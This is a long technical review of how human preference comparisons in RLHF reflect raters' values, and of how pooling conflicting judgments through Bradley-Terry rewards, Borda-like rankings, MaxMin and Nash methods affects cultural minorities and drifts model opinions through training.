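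The researchers also estimated how far the chosen and rejected answers differed on Schwartz's ten basic values, and divided the pairs into four equal groups by the size of this difference. If values drove the choices, participants should have mentioned them more often as the difference grew. Participants cited values in 5.7% of comments for the most similar pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% for the two middle groups, and only 10.4% for the pairs that differed most.

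The 11.4% probably underestimates how often values influenced a choice, because people don't always state what influenced them. A rater who prefers the answer telling the user with the job offer to talk to his father first may write only that it was "more helpful", because it seems obvious that good family advice includes the father. The comments also concerned whole conversations rather than single choices, and a model sorted them. Still, a developer who treats every pick as a vote for the values in the winning answer will often be wrong, and sometimes the rater will have picked the better-written answer despite its values.

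A choice can also depend on beliefs about the AI. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing pairs of driving videos. All the videos showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious video more often. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had watched no video beforehand. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence, from 138 people.

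The participants presumably valued safety just as much after the video and changed their minds only about the car. Similarly, a rater who thinks chatbots give poor advice about families might prefer the answer that tells the user to talk to his father, without believing that fathers deserve a say.

### Wishes that do not fit into a comparison

In PRISM's opening survey, participants described their ideal AI in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded all 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of participants, followed by friendliness and care at 23%.

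People who asked for truth wanted different things. Most wrote "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the AI to present all sides so they could make up their own minds, while others wanted reputable sources or an expert consensus. A smaller group referred to science, peer review or fact-checking. Others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and rejected "political correctness". A reply on vaccine safety that follows the medical consensus would satisfy a person who trusts expert sources and annoy one who suspects that experts hide things. If these two people compared the same pair of replies on vaccine safety, each could choose the one they considered more truthful and they could still pick opposite replies. One PRISM participant who asked about Covid vaccines considered the factually correct replies propaganda.

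People may also fail to recognise the quality they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a person who values truth can give feedback that rewards false answers.

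Many participants attached conditions to their wishes. One wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another wanted the AI never to sound human unless the user asked for it. Others set limits without exceptions, such as never recommending anything illegal. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons cannot capture such distinctions. This is true of a single comparison but less clearly true of a large dataset. A reward model takes the prompt into account, so it could learn the condition if raters picked polite replies to ordinary questions and rude ones when the user had asked for an insult. The dataset would need prompts of both kinds, and no row would show which part of the prompt had mattered to the rater. A row would also record an absolute prohibition the same way as a mild dislike.

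The survey also has weaknesses. Its question invited people to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, and unsurprisingly many did. Two people who independently coded the same replies agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The replies are also a poor guide to what people value in the rest of their lives. Of 1,500 participants, one asked for an AI that honours elders and five asked for a devout one. Elders and religion surely matter to far more of them, but they were describing a good machine, and many may never have thought that a machine should respect elders. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers are also judging a machine, so their choices may leave out priorities they would name at once if asked about their family or country.

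### Were suitable answers on offer?

A rater can only choose from the answers on the screen. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, both groups of raters will choose among those, and the dataset won't record this difference between them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or public speaking, in a language of their country, and chose among four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. The researchers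 picked the other three to cover the two ends and the middle of a value dimension.

Most of the requests used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, diversity and participation. The researchers gave each participant an average score between 0 and 1 on each dimension. They also had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales.

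People's scores centred on the middle and spread widely in every direction. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. In Hindi, some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks. The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Many people therefore preferred the standard answer, though perhaps not for its values. Without those cases, a typical participant's score on each dimension rests on only three or four choices. A person who chose at random four times among the two ends and the middle would land at least a quarter of the scale away from the centre 37% of the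 time, so some of the spread among people is likely to be noise.

The five countries' distributions also looked similar, even though the same two dimensions clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday, non-political requests do not bring out national differences, though people within each country still differ considerably. Noise would also make the countries look alike. Either way, a developer can't use survey findings about a country's values to predict which answers people there will choose.

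### Widening the choice

Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly and independently, with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one expressing traditional values, and 30% included at least one expressing survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

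The researchers' alternative, negatively correlated sampling, makes an answer less likely to appear if the set already contains a similar one. In practice, they asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although they named neither in the instruction.

They then tested whether the wider choice improves training. GPT-4o played a rater who cared about a single value and always picked the answer that expressed it most, so the data contained none of the guessing or mixed motives of human raters. The researchers trained Llama models on these picks and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model expressed the value more than the original did. A rate of 50% means that training changed nothing. For Llama 3.3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the results were:

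| Value the simulated rater preferred | Four independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Four answers written together by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

With either of the usual ways of generating answers, a rater who cared only about tradition would have had almost no effect on the model. Drawing on 21 different models hardly helped, because their answers were similar. The wider choice of answers did not always work. When the researchers put ten examples of the preferred answers into the prompt instead of training the model, a smaller Llama model expressed survival values more than the original only 43% of the time. Because the same judge picked the answers and scored the results, the experiment shows what a model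 can learn from a set of answers, but not whether people would prefer the outcome.

The team used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters, who came from the same five countries as the survey's participants but were different people. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ, which PRISM seldom allows. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which gives some evidence of whether values influenced it.

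Raters can still choose only among the answers one model produces when asked for diverse values. Even with the new method, 40% of the sets in the team's test had no traditional answer, and the team measured coverage on only two dimensions. A rater who thinks the grieving user should observe a particular mourning rite may still find that none of the four answers mentions a rite.

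## How conflicting judgments are combined into one reward

Raters will disagree even when they see a good range of answers and choose based on their values. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so fitting it means resolving these disagreements. The Bradley-Terry formula sets the rule for doing so, whether or not the developer had one in mind.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

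Suppose a user writes that their mother has died. Reply A offers secular comfort, and reply B draws on the user's religion. Of the raters, 70% prefer A by 1 unit of reward and 30% prefer B by 4 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the majority picks A 73.1% of the time, and someone in the minority picks it 1.8% of the time. The dataset pools their picks:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 \approx 0.517$$

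A 51.7% win rate for A corresponds to a single reward gap of $\ln(0.517/0.483)$, or about 0.07 in A's favour. But B's average utility, the mean of what an answer is worth to each rater, is 0.5 higher, because A's average minus B's is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$.

The next stage of training can magnify even a small gap of 0.07. If the starting model gives the two replies equally often, a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ leaves A's share at about 52%. With $\beta = 0.05$ the share rises to about 80%, and with $\beta = 0.02$ to about 97%. The extreme case is sometimes called *preference collapse*. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes models that often give the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

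The minority could not have prevented this by preferring B more strongly. If they had always picked B, A would still have won 51.2% of the pooled comparisons. If they had preferred B by only 1 unit, A would have won 59%. Moving from this mild preference to an absolute one changes the result by about eight percentage points, because the logistic curve flattens out as preferences get stronger.

Using the true average utility instead of the fitted gap would not produce a compromise either. At $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.5 in B's favour would almost eliminate reply A, although 70% of raters mildly preferred it. The rule for combining judgments determines which reply gets the higher reward, and a low penalty weight then makes the model produce that reply almost every time.

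### The voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's religion or their understanding of "helpful". The paper proves that preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other available answers.

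At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates. This holds when there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give every answer whatever score fits best.

A Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. If raters always pick the answer they like better, each rater adds to an answer's count only the share of the alternatives that the rater likes less. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the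 majority and badly hurts the pupils who need the money.

The count also depends on which other answers happen to be available. Suppose that 60% of raters rank a religious reply first, a secular reply second and a clumsier version of the secular reply last. The other 40% rank the secular reply first, its clumsier version second and the religious reply last. If everyone chooses according to these rankings, and all pairs come up equally often, the results are:

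| Reply | Against the religious reply | Against the secular reply | Against the clumsier secular reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Secular | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsier secular | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The secular reply gets the highest reward although 60% of raters prefer the religious one. Without the clumsier version, the religious reply would win. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider this problem especially natural for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The problem matters for cultural minorities because the near-duplicates will mostly be versions of what the model already tends to write, and Zhang and colleagues found that this seldom expresses traditional values. One proposed fix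 gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count.

Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If half of those who wanted the religious reply falsely claimed to prefer the clumsy secular reply to the good one, the good one's average would fall to 55% and the religious reply would win.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to. This is fair when there are many answers and people rank low whatever they strongly dislike, but wrong for the two replies to the grieving user, where 30% of raters strongly object to the winner. If developers reduce each pair to a majority label before fitting the reward, even a 51.7% preference for A can become a win for A, with no record of the margin.

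Actual reward models can also depart from the Borda order because they score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model that simply adds up weighted features of an answer can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked one.

### What pooled picks cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. The grieving user's case shows why. If every rater preferred A by just 0.07, A would also win 51.7% of comparisons, and it would be the better answer by average utility. A developer with one pick per rater could not tell this nearly indifferent population from the divided one.

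Asking each rater twice would help tell the two populations apart. If repeated picks were independent, members of the divided population would repeat their choice 71% of the time and members of the indifferent one only 50%. Halpern and colleagues cite a more general result that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater and how common they are. So the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for finding raters without real preferences could also help find minorities with strong ones.

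The usual method ranks answers correctly if people's opinions vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer. Cultural disagreement is unlikely to meet that condition, since opinions about a religious reply probably vary far more than opinions about a recipe. The practical effect is less clear. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports that, in simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, standard reward learning failed to match the population's true preferences 12% of the time, and a different way of fitting the reward cut this to 8%.

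Developers can detect hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They trained these on Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop shows that something unrecorded affected the choices, but not what it was or which raters were responsible.

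### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward. They define a group's *alignment gap* as how much worse the shared model does, by the group's own reward, than a model trained for that group alone. According to their theorem, the gap for group $u$ is at least

$$c \sum_{k} \eta_k \, d(u,k)$$

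where $\eta_k$ is group $k$'s share of the feedback, $d(u,k)$ measures how differently groups $u$ and $k$ choose, and $c$ is a positive constant. A small group with unusual preferences should therefore expect a large gap.

The result is less dramatic than its name suggests, because no single model can be the best possible one for two groups that want different things, however its developers train it. The formula also fails for some populations with three or more groups, though not for those with only two. Suppose three groups of equal size pick A 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. The pooled rate is 50%, the same as the middle group's rate, so that group has no gap, but the formula gives it one.

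The proposed remedy borrows the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can for its worst-off members. First, an algorithm sorts the raters into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their picks, refits each model to its new members, and repeats until the groups settle. Training then pursues the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big(\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

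At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin training produced positive, short ones. The conflict was easy to settle because neither group minded what the other wanted.

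The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 playing the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues made three pairs of groups with different preferences. When the two groups in one pair were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, worse than tossing a coin. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the result for the first group, followed by the second:

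| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The abstract reports an improvement of over 33% for minorities. This appears to be the rise from 45.1% to 60.0% in the first pair, the largest of the three at 15 percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues also seem to have trained the MaxMin models on equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against it, the second group gained eight, two and three points. With 50 test prompts, differences of that size could be due to chance. The majority did better under a single reward at some other group sizes, but by about one point at most.

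The method has other drawbacks. It needs a separate reward model for each group, a number of groups fixed in advance (two in these experiments), and several choices from each rater that can be traced to that rater. Every group counts equally, whatever its size, so a handful of people with extreme demands could steer the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

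MaxMin also depends on which reply counts as zero for each group, and preference data cannot determine this. Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, while MaxMin compares their levels across groups. In the example of the grieving user, ignoring the penalty, suppose each group's less-liked reply counts as zero. The majority then gains at most 1 and the minority at most 4, so equalising their gains means giving A 80% of the time. If each group's favourite reply counts as zero instead, MaxMin equalises their losses, and the model gives A only 20% of the time.

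### How much average utility can be lost

A more modest demand is that training should at least serve people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure failure to do this with *distortion*, a concept from the theory of voting:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case over populations of}\;\; \frac{\text{average utility of the best possible model}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

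A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get half the utility that the best possible model would give them. That model must stay as close to the starting model as the trained one does. Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and they pick A over B with probability $\sigma(s(u_A - u_B))$. The number $s$, which Gölz and colleagues call $\beta$, measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better. It is unrelated to the penalty weight.

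On this scale, with $s = 4$, the secular reply (A) is worth 0.25 to each member of the majority, and the religious reply (B) is worth 1 to each member of the minority. The averages are 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, so the best average is about 1.7 times what a model that always gave A would achieve.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

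$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

Their proof uses an example in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values that answer at 0 and every other answer at some tiny amount. With suitable group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so the data don't identify the only answer that anyone values highly.

Without a penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this expression:

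| $s$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can rule out | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable raters make the worst case worse because a rater who nearly always picks the better answer reveals almost nothing about how much better it is. When a rater hesitates, the hesitation at least suggests that the difference is small.

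Adding the penalty can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially with $s$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, answer $c$ is very common in the comparison data, but the starting model almost never gives it. Most people love $c$, like $a$ slightly and get nothing from $b$, which only a tiny minority loves. Nearly all comparisons are between $c$ and either $a$ or $b$, and $b$ wins slightly more of these than $a$ does because of the few people who love it. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. The penalty keeps the trained model from using $c$, so it gives $b$ almost every time, even though almost nobody benefits from it.

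Gölz and colleagues recommend *Nash learning from human feedback*, which does not give each answer a single score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and it achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It can still disregard minority preferences. With no penalty and only two replies to choose from, it would give the grieving user reply A every time, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons.

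### The dispute over how badly RLHF does

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. If the two match, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to $s$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. If they differ, in a case the researchers call representative, the distortion grows roughly with $s \times B$, where $B$ is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. If an answer is a thousand times as common in one source as in the other, $B$ is about 7.

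The two papers are compatible, and Haghtalab is an author of both. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and left the matched case open. Oko and colleagues worked out how the loss depends on the mismatch, assuming also that developers clip the rewards, which keeps extreme scores from dominating. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users have different preferences. However, a loss proportional to $s$ can still be large when people choose reliably, as the table's third column shows.

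Which assumption is more realistic depends on how developers collect comparisons. In the original method, the fine-tuned model writes the answers that raters compare and also serves as the reference for the penalty, so the match is close. Datasets such as PRISM, with answers from 21 models, match any one model less well. Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch by using a wider range of answers to bring out traditional values. In theory this could lower average utility, but without it the data would contain hardly any information about answers that reflect those values.

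### Would a good average satisfy a minority?

Both sides of this dispute judge a model by average utility. Suppose a model gives 95% of its users exactly what they want and the other 5% nothing of value. Its average utility is 0.95 out of a possible 1, so the best achievable average is at most about 1.05 times as high. Someone worried about the 5% would be unlikely to consider the model a success.

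Average utility can favour a minority, as it does with the grieving user, but only when its members care enough to make up for their smaller numbers. A minority of 30% must care more than 2.3 times as much as the majority. A community with a settled but mild preference for its own mourning customs would lose. Other standards also give weight to how evenly utility is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first answer.

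Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. Their method gives every group on a list the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population, even if the groups overlap. The benchmark for each group is the best single mix of answers for that group. The method can meet this guarantee because, like personalised and country-specific rewards, it no longer gives everyone the same answers.

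The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This means it got about 93% of the utility it could have had from a single mix of coffees, instead of 78%. The guarantee is strongest when a group's members share a favourite answer and weaker when they disagree, as Ali and colleagues found within groups of Black, White, liberal and conservative raters. Developers must also list the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to, so an unlisted community gets no protection of its own.

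### Several acceptable answers, one winner

Raters who prefer different answers may still find each other's answers acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing a single winner can therefore discard answers that most raters would also have accepted. Its example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya left British rule, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

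One study recruited Malaysians from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds, 20 of whom remained in the final analysis. A language model wrote prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, and three models each supplied one answer. Three participants read each prompt and marked each answer as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. On 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. A rule that kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded the other accepted answers.

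Some of the discarded answers reflected a recognisable local point of view. On one prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical cultural advice. Two also accepted an answer that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult, but aggregation would have discarded it.

The finding that 79% of prompts had more than one answer with majority support is weaker evidence of hidden consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. Chua and colleagues respond that participants did not accept answers indiscriminately, because the answers each person accepted usually had majority support, between 71% and 100% of the time depending on the person. But random acceptance would produce about 88%, which is within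 that range. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they chose deliberately, but the paper presents only a few examples.

The study also claims that picking one winner changes which answer looks most popular. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although participants accepted answers in all three positions about equally often. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and one would expect this pattern if the analysis gave most ties to the answer listed first.

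Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. In RLHF, two answers that raters like equally get equal rewards, and both can survive training. The risk of losing one is greater when raters slightly prefer the other, because a low penalty weight can turn that slight lead into near-total dominance. Raters in a forced comparison also cannot accept both 1957 and 1963, whereas the Malaysian participants could.

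## How much of the raters' values reaches the trained model

Researchers who followed language models through each stage of training found that the base model and the examples in supervised fine-tuning often influence the final model's values more than the raters' comparisons do. Two earlier studies, which compared models with opinion surveys, had seemed to support the common assumption that a model trained with RLHF ends up with its raters' values.

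### American polls before and after human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and recorded the probability that each model gave to each option. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, include:

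| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model matched liberals and strong conservatives about equally well, and poor people better than rich ones. The later model was closer to liberals and to the rich. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's trained models resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They also warn against inferring who the raters were from the polls, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models.

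The later model was also further from every group in the table, including liberals. It often gave one option a probability above 99%. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while real liberals disagree among themselves. Training seems to have turned the most common liberal answer into almost the only answer, much as a low penalty weight can turn a slight majority among raters into near-certainty.

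The trained models' resemblance to the raters is loose in other ways. Bangladeshis were one of the two largest nationalities in OpenAI's survey of its contractors, and Bangladesh is mostly Muslim, but Muslims were not among the groups that the trained models matched best. There is also no obvious reason why Filipino and Bangladeshi freelancers would share American liberals' opinions of American politics. Hardly any of the contractors were over 65, and the trained models matched older Americans poorly, but the base models also matched them poorly without any influence from raters. AI21's model trained with human feedback stayed close to AI21's base models. OpenAI may also have made changes besides adding human feedback between davinci and text-davinci-003.

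### The same shift with GPT-4 as the rater

Developers of open models sometimes release the versions from each stage of training, which lets outsiders see at which stage a change happened. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used such versions to study four assistants built on Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral.

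In one test, language models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and tried to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time, and its accuracy for the three groups differed by little more than one percentage point. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy for all three dialects, but most for American English. One fine-tuned version scored 15 points higher on American English than on Indian English, and 10 points higher than on Nigerian English. Preference training changed the results much less.

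Fine-tuning data also affected performance in other languages. The developers of Tülu 2 meant to train the assistant in English, but 13% of their fine-tuning examples were in other languages. Fine-tuning improved the model's reading comprehension in all nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested. These are differences in skill rather than values, but they too arose mainly before the model was trained on preference data.

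To compare opinions, the team used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The Llama 2 base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while the assistant Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The base model was already 0.3 points closer to Americans than to Jordanians and 1.4 points closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents. In Llama 2 Chat, these gaps grew to 4.5 and 3.1 points. The other assistants showed similar trends. None moved clearly towards the US relative to Germany or Australia.

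American raters could have directly caused the shift only in Llama 2 Chat, the one assistant of the four that learned from human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the answers for the other three, so any influence from human raters would have been indirect, through the human feedback OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell how much of Llama 2 Chat's change came from its raters, because Meta did not release the version between fine-tuning and preference training.

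### A bias that stayed in the reward model

One of the four assistants, Starling, came with a public reward model. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the reward model to score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, only Morocco scored higher than the United States. The reward model's ranking of about twenty countries closely matched Americans' opinions of them in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023.

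A reward model's leanings do not always pass into the language model. Starling's ranking of the countries correlated poorly with the reward model's and closely with that of Mistral 7B, its base model. A reward model scores only answers to the training prompts, so if none of them is about which country is best, the reward model's leanings on that subject have no effect and the base model's remain.

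Ryan and colleagues ranked the language model's preferences by the probability it assigned to each sentence, not by its free responses, so they might have missed some influence. Still, a developer who inspected only the reward model would have expected a pro-American ranking that the assistant did not have. Similarly, an opinion shared by every rater on a project may not reach the model if the prompts never touch on it.

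### Tracking opinions through training

Bhatia and colleagues trained their own models and tested them at regular intervals during training. At each interval, the model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions from PRISM, which covered 11 subjects, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the subject. The model's stance on a subject is the average of these estimates, and its *drift* is the change in that average over a stage of training. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. A stance is closest to a stated value, because the questions mostly concern one subject at a time and do not measure how a model weighs two values against each other.

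The team fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a popular dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a popular dataset of instructions that text-davinci-003 wrote and answered. Neither dataset's creators intended to teach models a position on immigration. When the team trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and it was already near its peak after 9% of the training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets. On the subjects tested, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral, and most of the neutral ones that the team examined were refusals, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

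Next came preference training with three methods: PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does without the reference model. After training on a dataset called UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer had changed as follows:

| Subject | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
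| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as "minimal to no value drift". That fits about half of the table, but the change of 0.27 on climate is larger than the 0.15 that they attribute to fine-tuning on Alpaca. When the same data was used with DPO instead, the change on climate was 0.01, so a study that used only DPO would have found almost no effect.

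These figures are also weak evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback. The team's other preference dataset, HH-RLHF, contains human judgments from the mostly American workers Anthropic hired in 2022. Training on it barely changed the model's stance on abortion. The study's evidence that human comparisons hardly change a model's values therefore comes from one company's early raters.

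Human raters may also have influenced the fine-tuning stage, although nobody compared answers at that stage. OpenAI had trained both GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 with human feedback before the models generated the answers in WildChat and Alpaca. If OpenAI's raters rewarded GPT-3.5 for declining to take sides, a Llama model that imitates GPT-3.5 will learn to decline too. In this way, the values of one company's raters can reach another developer's model without any input from that developer's own raters.

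### Two answers with the same opinion

Preference training had so little effect in many cases because the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues found this in most pairs in both datasets, where the answers differed more in length, tone and style. When a rater picks the clearer of two neutral answers about immigration, that choice does not train the model to become less neutral.

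An earlier audit of HH-RLHF suggests the same. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 6,501 texts from the dataset with the value that best described each. Information seeking accounted for 37%, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and the rights of people and animals for 3%. The labels seem to reflect a conversation's topic more than the rater's values, and the audit covered both chosen and rejected answers, so it can't show which values raters favoured. But if few conversations touch on justice, raters have few chances to express a view of it.

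Bhatia and colleagues then tested pairs of answers that actually disagree. They had a Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then made two versions of the data, one with the supporting answer always chosen and one with the opposing answer always chosen. DPO training on the first version raised the smaller Llama model's support for abortion by 0.84, and training on the second raised its opposition by 0.90. On immigration, the changes were 0.53 and 0.46.

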